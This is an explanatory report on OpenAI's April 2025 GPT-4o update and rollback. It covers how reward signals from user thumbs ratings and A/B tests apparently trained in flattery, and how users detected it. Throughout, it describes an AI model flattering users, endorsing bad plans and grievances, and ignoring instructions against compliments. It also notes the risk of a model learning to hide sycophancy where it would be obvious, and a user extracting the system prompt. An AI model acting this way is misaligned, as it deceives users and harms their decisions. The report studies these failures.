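# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025: what users noticed and what they missed

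## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version (the April update) flattered users so heavily that people began mocking it publicly that weekend. On 28 April, OpenAI started rolling it back to the version from late March (the March version). The company published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

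OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, so a change to it reached users who had never asked for a new version. OpenAI counted five major updates in the model's first year, all under the name GPT-4o.

### Praise, undue agreement and disposition

Users complained of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The word implies a motive when applied to people. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace it back to ancient Greece and describe the older idea as calculated insincerity for personal gain. For a language model, the word describes only a pattern in the replies, and nobody has to assume a motive.

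Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. A popular definition, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), covers replies that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more widely as a loss of independent judgement, with or without a factual error. The wider definition suits the April update better because people had mostly brought the model ideas, plans and feelings, which have no set of correct answers to check a reply against.

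Sycophancy can take the obvious form of praising users or their ideas more than they deserve. A less obvious form is undue agreement, where the model endorses a claim, plan or grievance it should have challenged, with or without compliments.

Two invented exchanges show the difference between praise and undue agreement. In the first, a man pastes in a cover letter with two spelling mistakes and asks for corrections. The reply opens with "This is one of the strongest letters I have ever read" and then corrects both mistakes. The praise does him little harm, since he still gets the corrections. In the second, a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday and that she will skip the sister's wedding over it. The reply, in a level tone and without complimenting her, calls this a reasonable boundary and offers to draft the message. This is undue agreement because the reply never questions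 whether a forgotten birthday is reason enough to miss a wedding.

Praise and agreement with false claims also seem to be separate inside models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal activity over replies that showed a behaviour and over replies that did not, and took the difference as a "direction" for that behaviour. They then added that direction to the model's activity while it was writing. Adding the praise direction increased praise but barely changed agreement with false claims, and adding the agreement direction did the reverse. They tested openly available models such as Qwen3-30B, mostly on sums and simple facts, so the result applies to GPT-4o only by analogy. If it does apply, a company could remove the compliments without reducing the agreement with false claims.

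A warm tone does not reliably indicate either form. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A reply can show understanding for the user's taste and still call the poem flawed, while a curt "I like the poem" is pure deference. The researchers also had a model rewrite human comments that told people they were in the wrong, aiming to make the comments more considerate while keeping the verdict. The verdict survived in 97.9% of cases, but common automatic measures scored the rewritten comments as more sycophantic. A user who judges by tone could probably make the same mistake.

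Both forms are dispositions, meaning tendencies that show across many replies and can't be identified with certainty from one. "Great job" is a fitting answer to a five-year-old who has done a sum, but an odd one to an engineer. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures excess praise by taking the praise in a reply and subtracting what the contribution and the person warrant, with a minimum score of zero. It found excess praise in 12.0% of replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rate also varied by subject, and for Sonnet 4.6 it was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. Real conversations show a similar spread. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted by the software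 developer Simon Willison on his weblog.

If 12% of a model's replies contain excess praise, each independently of the others, a user who reads ten replies has about a 28% chance of seeing none. Telling a model with a 12.0% rate from one with a 15.1% rate takes roughly 1,900 replies from each, at the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power). A disposition that ordinary users notice in a weekend has to be much stronger than a difference of this size, or much more conspicuous when it appears.

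### How OpenAI made an update, and the rule it had written

OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company produced a new version of the model. In training, the model writes replies to sample prompts and receives scores for them, called reward signals, which make it more likely to write the kinds of reply that score highly. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies in ChatGPT.

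Before a release, OpenAI ran the candidate model through prepared sets of test questions, and staff talked with it in hands-on checks that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. After release, OpenAI can still adjust how the model responds without retraining it by changing the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that precede every conversation.

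OpenAI also had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", the edition of 12 February 2025 says that the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that the assistant should not change its stance merely to agree (OpenAI, 2025). When users want criticism of their work or ideas, it should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec partly a description and partly a target, so a breach does not prove that anyone ignored it.

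In one of the worked examples under the rule, a user submits a short poem about a fast-food meal in a hotel room, calls it a haiku and asks for an opinion. OpenAI labels one sample reply compliant and another a violation, though both are full of compliments. The compliant reply mentions that the poem does not follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, and suggests adding a sensory detail. OpenAI faults the other reply for not mentioning the syllables. Someone who saw only that second reply and did not know the haiku form would find nothing to object to.

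The April update broke this rule so openly that the press noticed within days. On 29 April, Nolan (2025) compared the new behaviour with the rule in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' own documents, later used the update as an example of a model failing to do so.

### From rollout to rollback

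- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began rolling out the April update. Inside the company it went by the name HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.
- Friday 25 April: The rollout finished. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on the social network X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", as BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) records. The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers memory, science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", with no word about praise. The same day Altman conceded on X that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix, in a post that PC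 Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass kisser* (2025) reproduces.
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: Users filled social media with examples of the flattery, which, in the words of MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), "quickly became the subject of mockery". Late on Sunday Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to dampen the behaviour. By then, on Hill and Valentino-DeVries' account, the company had already decided to return to the March version, known internally as GG.
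- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began the full rollback. It took around 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.
- Tuesday 29 April: Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day; Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) has the text. OpenAI published its first explanation, in which it called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.
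- Friday 2 May: OpenAI published the longer explanation, with the account of training and testing. On his weblog Willison (2025), who had found the first one "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault lay in an AI's personality.

Altman's Sunday post blamed more than one update. The March version was among them, so OpenAI went back to a model that its chief executive had just called too flattering. When he made his concession on Friday, the April rollout had only just finished, and he may have had the March version partly in mind. That post is therefore weaker evidence of how fast users noticed the April update than the weekend's complaints are.

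Most public information about the company's side comes from OpenAI or its employees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) observed that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

### Two senses of "subtle"

On 2 May OpenAI wrote that it had not proactively announced the release because it considered it "a fairly subtle update". Its prepared tests of behaviour "generally looked good", and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who checked it by hand said that it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update and complained "right away".

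A trait can be subtle in two senses. Metrics may barely change or may seem to improve as the trait grows, or people may read the replies and notice nothing wrong. The flattery in the April update was subtle in the first sense, but many readers noticed it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it counted a pleased user as a good result in its thumbs data and usage figures. To recognize the flattery, a reader only had to see a reply call an idea brilliant and know that the idea was ordinary.

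Conversely, a benchmark with thousands of replies can detect the difference between 12.0% and 15.1%, which no single user is likely to notice. Research had mostly relied on such measurements. When Batzner and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2025, they found that it did not evaluate how people perceive sycophancy.

Not everyone noticed the change. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its explanations how many of its 500 million weekly users did, and the people who post screenshots are not a random sample of them. Chris Smith, who covered the story for BGR on Monday 28 April, had hardly used ChatGPT over the weekend and had seen nothing himself. When he asked GPT-4o about its sycophancy, it first denied the problem. After he had it search the web for the complaints, it agreed that excessive sycophancy was a real problem. That could be a proper response to new evidence or another case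 of agreeing with the user, and one conversation is not enough to tell which.

The weekend's complaints show most clearly that users noticed praise. MacRumors described the model as "unnaturally effusive", and users described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries objected to unearned flattery and to being told they were geniuses. OpenAI said on 2 May that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Most of these are kinds of undue agreement. Some of the screenshots showed extreme examples of it, but they are weak evidence that users would have noticed such agreement in a level tone, without the compliments.

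## How the flattery was trained in and passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI traced the flattery to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, which trains the model with reward signals.

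OpenAI combined several reward signals, including whether replies were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, so changing the weights can change the model's behaviour even if the signals stay the same.

The April update also combined many small changes to the training process, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy by weakening a primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not explain what this signal measured or how much influence it had lost.

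The only part of the update OpenAI described in any detail was the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its two statements about that signal do not quite match. On 29 April OpenAI presented learning from the ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models, but on 2 May it called the signal an addition. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had earlier used the ratings only indirectly, for example to choose training material, but it did not explain the difference.

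Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. In its published account, OpenAI more cautiously attributes the shift to several changes in combination and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified it. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback.

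### A toy example of the weights

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. A user shares a business plan with a serious gap in it. A candid reply points out the gap, and scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal. A flattering reply calls the plan brilliant, and scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

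- candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w
- flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering reply scores higher once 0.5 + 0.4w exceeds 0.8 − 0.2w, which happens when w is above 0.5.

Flattery can become more common well before that point, because reinforcement learning shifts probabilities and does not simply pick the top scorer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealized formula for the result. It multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that the model flatters in 20% of cases before reinforcement learning, and that β is 10:

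| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid score | Flattering score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 73% |

With the primary signal alone, training almost eliminates the flattery. When the thumbs signal is added at a weight of 0.3, the candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one, but the model flatters nearly six times as often as it would without the thumbs signal. OpenAI may have meant something like this when it said the primary signal had held sycophancy in check.

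In the same example, changes that look harmless separately can produce much more flattery together. Suppose the thumbs signal raises w to 0.3 and some other change dilutes the primary signal by the same amount. Either change alone gives 7% flattery, but both together give 31%. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so the example shows only that OpenAI's explanation could work.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts and thumbs

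Meta ran an experiment of this kind on its own chatbot, using heart reactions instead of thumbs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a separate model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward signal, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside signals for helpfulness and safety.

In a live A/B test, the version with weight 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the signal, and the version with weight 0.3 received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The replies became more cheerful. Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, so the share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every turn of a conversation that the user had not ended. Han and colleagues did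 not measure sycophancy, but they showed that a model can get more approval while its replies become less helpful.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, a different Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied thumbs ratings for characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They judged predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and the researchers compared the result with the ChatGPT episode. Users also often skipped the rating when the model asked a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead. A model trained on such ratings learns to answer at length when it should ask a question. The team kept the predicted ratings only as one aid in choosing examples for fine-tuning.

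These findings fit *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025). Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, inferred that OpenAI had probably trained a model to predict thumbs ratings, and that GPT-4o could too easily raise the score that model gave it. He also quoted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so someone rating a verdict on a business plan usually hopes the plan is good.

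### Where the tendency came from

In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training strengthens or weakens tendencies that a model already has. If a model almost never gives the flattering reply before training, the reward has very little to amplify. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, which implies that GPT-4o already had some tendency toward it before April.

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about where this tendency begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large models agreed with a user's stated opinion before any post-training, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues attributed more of the tendency to human approval, and their paper became the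 standard reference. Also in 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues think the earlier studies partly measured different things. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished assistants. When they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, every base model already shifted towards B, and shifted further for a professor's claim than for one from an unreliable source. They also objected to the models' answers without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model.

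Models seem to learn deference to a claim from ordinary text, and post-training seems to teach them to give way when a user objects. Both behaviours differ from praising the user, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison on GPT-4o. Still, the research makes it unlikely that the thumbs signal created GPT-4o's agreeableness from nothing.

### Memory and the system prompt

OpenAI said that the April update tried to improve, among other things, ChatGPT's memory, which lets the model use information from a person's earlier conversations in a new one. The company had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. It did not describe the cases or say how many there were.

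A model with a record of someone's hopes and opinions plausibly has more to agree with, so memory may have made the flattery much stronger for some people than for others. OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish that. Lambert pointed out that the effect is very hard to test for before a release, because testers would have to invent many users, each with a history of saved facts, instructions and past chats. Test questions put to an empty account wouldn't reveal it.

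OpenAI's longer explanation, published on 2 May, also leaves out a cause that one of its employees had named in public. On 28 April Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix (VentureBeat, 2025). The explanation mentions the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, only as part of the remedy. Some of the flattery that users saw that weekend may have come from the system prompt rather than the training, and OpenAI has not said how much.

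### What the release checks measured

The checks before release should have caught the problem wherever it came from. OpenAI's test questions covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Mathematics and coding tests can't detect flattery, because a compliment before a correct answer doesn't make the answer wrong. The failure of the chat and personality tests is harder to excuse. OpenAI admitted that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, but it did not publish the questions or explain how it scored them. If the scoring rewarded warmth or encouragement, the flattery could have raised the results.

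OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance and models that mirror the user. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone could download.

Those public tests might not have caught the April update. The 2022 questions check whether a model adapts its answers to the user's political, philosophical or research views. If praise and agreement are as separate as Vennemeyer and colleagues found them to be in open models, a model could pass a test of agreement and still praise its user excessively. To catch the update reliably, OpenAI would have needed to test for praise too, using ordinary ideas and mediocre drafts that deserved a lukewarm response.

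OpenAI's safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone who wants help with an attack. A flattered user has no bad intentions, and the reply may contain nothing dangerous in itself. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Of the safety checks, these came closest to covering the worst replies of that weekend, but OpenAI did not report how the April update did on them. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and their results could not directly block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for its most advanced models and for risky new products. A personality update to a year-old model would probably not have qualified.

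### Why the A/B test favoured the update

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, and the company narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these with some users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of the version later called HH, which became the April update, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned each day or week had by then become an important measure at OpenAI.

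One weakness of the A/B test was its overlap with the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, then looked at thumbs ratings among the test results. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up will do well on that measure whether or not it has become more useful. In Meta's experiment, for example, anyone choosing by hearts alone would have released the version that got 28% more of them, even though it kept saying goodbye.

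The test also helped select for flattery. Shapira and colleagues prove that if you sample several replies from a model and always keep the one with the highest reward, any trait that is more common among the highest-scoring replies becomes more common in the output. Their proof covers replies, not whole models, but the same logic applies to choosing between models. If users tend to prefer the more flattering of several candidate models, a company that releases the users' favourite will tend to release a flattering model, even if none of its engineers wanted one.

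OpenAI's tests may also have been too short. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Compliments that please a user on the first day can become irritating by the tenth, and a short test would miss the change. Meta's tests of its chat characters lasted seven days each, but OpenAI did not say how long its own tests lasted.

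### The hands-on check

Of all OpenAI's testers, only the staff who tried the model by hand raised concerns. They were experienced and knew the Model Spec well, and the doubters among them included Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team objected that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

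OpenAI and the Times disagree about how clearly the staff identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts may be compatible. Staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a finding of the formal check, and OpenAI acknowledged having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". A complaint about over-the-top validation could also have reached the people in charge as a complaint about style. The Times's narrative places the Slack channel before the release but gives no date for it. However, a company has a reason to describe a warning it overruled as vague, and current or former employees may remember their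 warning as clearer than it was. OpenAI's internal messages would settle the matter, but neither account quotes them.

In both accounts, OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and the misgivings of some of its staff, and it went with the test results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such misgivings block a release. Lambert found the original choice understandable. In his view, researchers work by improving measured scores, and new models often behave unusually, so testers can easily doubt their sense that something is off.

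The check suggests that people could notice the flattery by talking with the model, at least if they knew its earlier versions and what the Model Spec required. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, most of whom lacked that knowledge.

### One trait, two verdicts from users

The update did well with users in the A/B test, but other users denounced it within days. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, while the complaints came from the most vocal part of a much larger public. An average can also hide a minority that strongly dislikes a change. For example, in a hypothetical test, 100 people use the old version an average of 3.8 days a week. With the new version, 90 of them use it 4 days a week and the other 10 use it only 3. The average rises to 3.9 days, so the test favors the new version.

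Users also gave thumbs ratings to individual replies, while the public complaints were about how the model tended to behave. A single warm reply to one's own idea is easy to like, so the same person could give a thumbs-up one day and post an angry screenshot the next without being inconsistent.

Users rate very few replies. In Meta's data, users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Those hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. If ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from a similarly narrow set of conversations, the training signal for all users depended heavily on moments when people were sharing something personal. OpenAI has not published the figures for ChatGPT.

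There is also evidence that ratings can favour replies that may not be good for the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a language model and flagged those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. Among rated interactions, the flagged ones had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average.

These ratings don't show whether a user noticed the flattery. Someone who takes "brilliant idea" as a sincere judgement may press the same button as someone who recognizes it as flattery and enjoys it anyway. OpenAI therefore could not have learned from its A/B test whether users had missed the flattery or had noticed it and liked it.

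### Was it inevitable?

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's chief executive for about three days in November 2023, thought the problem was larger than one bad update. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he called the flattery "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls". He saw the same flattery in Microsoft's Copilot and did not think OpenAI was unusually careless. He thought a company that keeps adjusting a model's personality towards whatever users respond to will end up with a model that flatters them, because people respond to flattery.

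OpenAI said it had made a correctable mistake in balancing its signals. Lambert also thought the change was a mistake, though he reported that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed it was deliberate. The people who train model behaviour at the leading companies had told him that user retention was not remotely on their minds. The Times reported that return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI, but this does not refute what Lambert was told, since the people who train a model may not be the ones who choose which version to release. The report does support Shear's argument, which requires only that a company choose between versions by how users respond, even if nobody has bad intentions.

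The March version also supports Shear's view. Altman included it among the updates that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, but OpenAI described the thumbs signal as new in April. If both are right, that signal can't explain the March version's flattery, and something more general in the training or selection must have contributed.

Training does not inevitably make a model more sycophantic. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, light training increases agreement with false beliefs only if agreement earns a higher reward, on average, than correction, and reduces it if correction earns more. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the toy example with w at 0.6, subtracting 0.06 from the flattering reply's score would make the two replies' scores equal, and the rate of flattery would stay at 20% instead of rising to 31%. Meta's lower weight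 on hearts likewise produced more hearts without the endless goodbyes, though helpfulness still fell a little.

Corrections like these require a measure of flattery that is independent of users' approval. A company can't penalize a trait it doesn't detect, and it can't tell that a weight is too high if all its metrics improve as the weight rises. OpenAI was probably right that it could correct the balance, but in April 2025 it had no such measure and had discounted the staff whose judgment might have served as one. It learned how far off the balance was only after it had released the model to the public.

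## How individual users noticed the change

A single user in April 2025 had far less evidence of the change than OpenAI did. The company could compare two versions of GPT-4o across many people, while the user had only the new version, some memory of the old one and whatever was on the screen. ChatGPT offered both versions under the same name, so users could not ask both the same question and compare the answers. VentureBeat counted six other models that users could choose, including o3 and GPT-4.5, but comparing GPT-4o with one of them would not have shown that GPT-4o had changed.

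### The cues in the replies

Many complaints compared ChatGPT with its earlier behaviour. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit user whose friend was asking ChatGPT about trouble in a relationship. The user wrote that ChatGPT had "historically" been good at this, but now it told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The user was complaining about undue agreement and mentioned no compliments to the friend. Nothing in the post suggests that the friend had noticed anything wrong.

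Users also compared the model with different earlier versions. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces a post from 18 April, six days before the April update began to roll out, that called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". eWeek traced the problem to the 27 March update. Someone who started using ChatGPT in April would have taken the March version as normal, even if people used to the February model had noticed a change.

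Stock phrases were easier to spot than a general shift in tone. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer", and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

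She wasn't sure how the model would treat a bad idea, and one compliment on one idea couldn't show her. Suppose half of a writer's outlines are good, and a model calls 60% of the good ones and 5% of the weak ones "a game-changer". An outline that gets this praise then has a 92% chance of being good, up from 50%. If the model uses the phrase for 95% of both kinds, the chance stays at 50%. The writer can't see these rates, but may notice when the model uses the phrase again for a plainly weak outline.

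Some phrases were also odd enough to stand out the first time users saw them. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that ChatGPT told one user "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". The user responded, "Oh God, please stop this."

Praise was most conspicuous when the question was trivial. If someone asks how to keep bananas from going brown and the reply begins "Amazing question!", they can tell that the question was ordinary without any expertise or memory of an earlier version. The same person may not know whether "amazing" is a fair description of the first chapter of a novel they submit. eWeek noted that GPT-4o might praise even nonsense queries, and some users went on to test it with deliberately absurd ones.

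Users with custom instructions, which ChatGPT is supposed to follow in every conversation, could sometimes spot a problem in a single reply, such as a compliment after they had written "do not compliment me". One popular X user complained that the updated model was ignoring such instructions. In the same post, the user said that their non-technical sister had written to say that ChatGPT kept validating her and that she was finding it hard to trust. This is second-hand, but it suggests that a person could notice the flattery without following AI news or knowing the slang for it. The ignored instructions are weaker evidence of a change, since models never follow instructions perfectly, and people who forbid compliments were probably already watching for them.

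A few people looked for the model's hidden instructions. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used a trick to extract GPT-4o's system prompt before and after OpenAI changed it. The earlier version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", and the later one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A model's output can misrepresent its instructions, so the texts may not be exact. If the first is roughly right, people who wrote to ChatGPT effusively probably got more effusive replies, and two users could disagree in good faith about how much the model had changed.

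### Why only a large jump stands out

An invented example shows how much a user can learn by reading replies. Suppose 10% of a model's replies open with flattery. One update raises this to 12%, and another to 60%. A user reads 20 replies after each update. At the original 10% rate, the number of flattering openings in 20 replies has a standard deviation (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.3.

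| Share of replies with a flattering opening | Expected in 20 replies | Chance of 5 or more in 20 | Expected in 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4% | 10,000 |
| 12% | 2.4 | 8% | 12,000 |
| 60% | 12 | over 99.9% | 60,000 |

The small rise adds 0.4 flattering openings, about a third of a standard deviation, which is too little for the user to notice. The large one adds ten, more than seven standard deviations, which the user would notice without counting.

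A user could in principle detect the small rise as well. The extra openings reach two standard deviations after about 900 replies. At 20 replies a day, that takes 45 days, but OpenAI replaced the March version after about four weeks. The user would also need to know the old rate exactly and keep a tally, which hardly anyone does.

Even a careful tally could mislead, because the rate of flattery depends on the subject. Suppose the model opens with flattery in 5% of replies to factual questions and 30% of replies to personal ones. A user whose questions are 20% personal will see flattery in 10% of replies. If a bad month at work raises that share to 28%, the user will see flattery in 12% of replies, even though the model hasn't changed.

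In 100,000 replies at the old rate, the number of flattering openings has a standard deviation of about 95. The small rise adds 2,000, or about 21 standard deviations, so a company with that many replies would be very likely to notice it if it counted flattering openings. OpenAI had plenty of replies, but it counted thumbs-ups and return visits. Counting flattering openings would still miss undue agreement expressed in a neutral tone.

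Complaints can provide some of the same information. Suppose 5,000 people each read 20 replies, and everyone who sees five or more flattering openings complains. The small rise would increase the number of complaints from about 215 to about 415. Someone who collected them all could see that something had changed, although about half of the complaints would have come in under the old version too. Real users don't follow a fixed rule about when to complain, and they also complain more when the subject is in the news.

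### Four methods that Reddit users described

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected users' accounts of how they detected sycophancy. On 1 January 2026 they searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members and no connection to OpenAI, for 73 keywords. They kept the results from July to December 2025, a total of 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users, then removed irrelevant material and grouped the rest into themes. They paraphrased every quotation to protect the users, so the wording only approximates what users wrote.

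The earliest of these posts came two months after the rollback, and some were about GPT-5. The study therefore covers how people detected sycophancy in ChatGPT after the April episode had made it a familiar complaint, and it can't show how they first noticed the April update.

The first method was to watch for recurring flattery. Users listed openings such as "Perfect", "Fantastic" and "Absolutely phenomenal question". One user asked about React, a tool for building web pages, and wanted to scream when told that this was the type of question that separates knowing React from understanding it. Some also saw the closing offer, "Would you like me to...", as a sign of people-pleasing, though a model can offer more help without flattering the user.

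This method works only as long as the model keeps using the phrases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a company trying to train away sycophancy might instead teach the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Users would then lose their easiest cue, and the model might still endorse bad plans.

Other users relied on what they already knew, which Noshin and colleagues call situated knowledge. They compared ChatGPT's feedback with what they knew about the quality of their own writing, or they planted a mistake. One user who had depended heavily on ChatGPT for a startup gave it weak business logic and found that it supported every suggestion. Others pretended to be someone else. Planting a flaw is the best of these tests for undue agreement, because the user knows in advance what a candid reply should object to. But it can't test for flaws the user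 doesn't recognize, which are the ones a startup founder most needs to be warned about.

A third group compared ChatGPT's answers with other sources, such as web searches, books and rival models. Some reported that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised, and one user advised checking at least three independent sources. Such a disagreement shows that at least one model misjudged the work, but the critical model may have been too harsh. Agreement between models is not strong evidence that praise is deserved, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that rival models also flatter.

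Finally, users looked for inconsistency by asking about the same thing in different ways, or noticed that the model had reversed itself. One user listed contradictory answers about dental care, medicine and cars, and concluded that ChatGPT seemed built to agree. Contradictions alone don't show this, because a language model's answers to the same question can vary by chance. A fairer test would repeat each wording several times and check whether the answers follow the user's apparent opinion.

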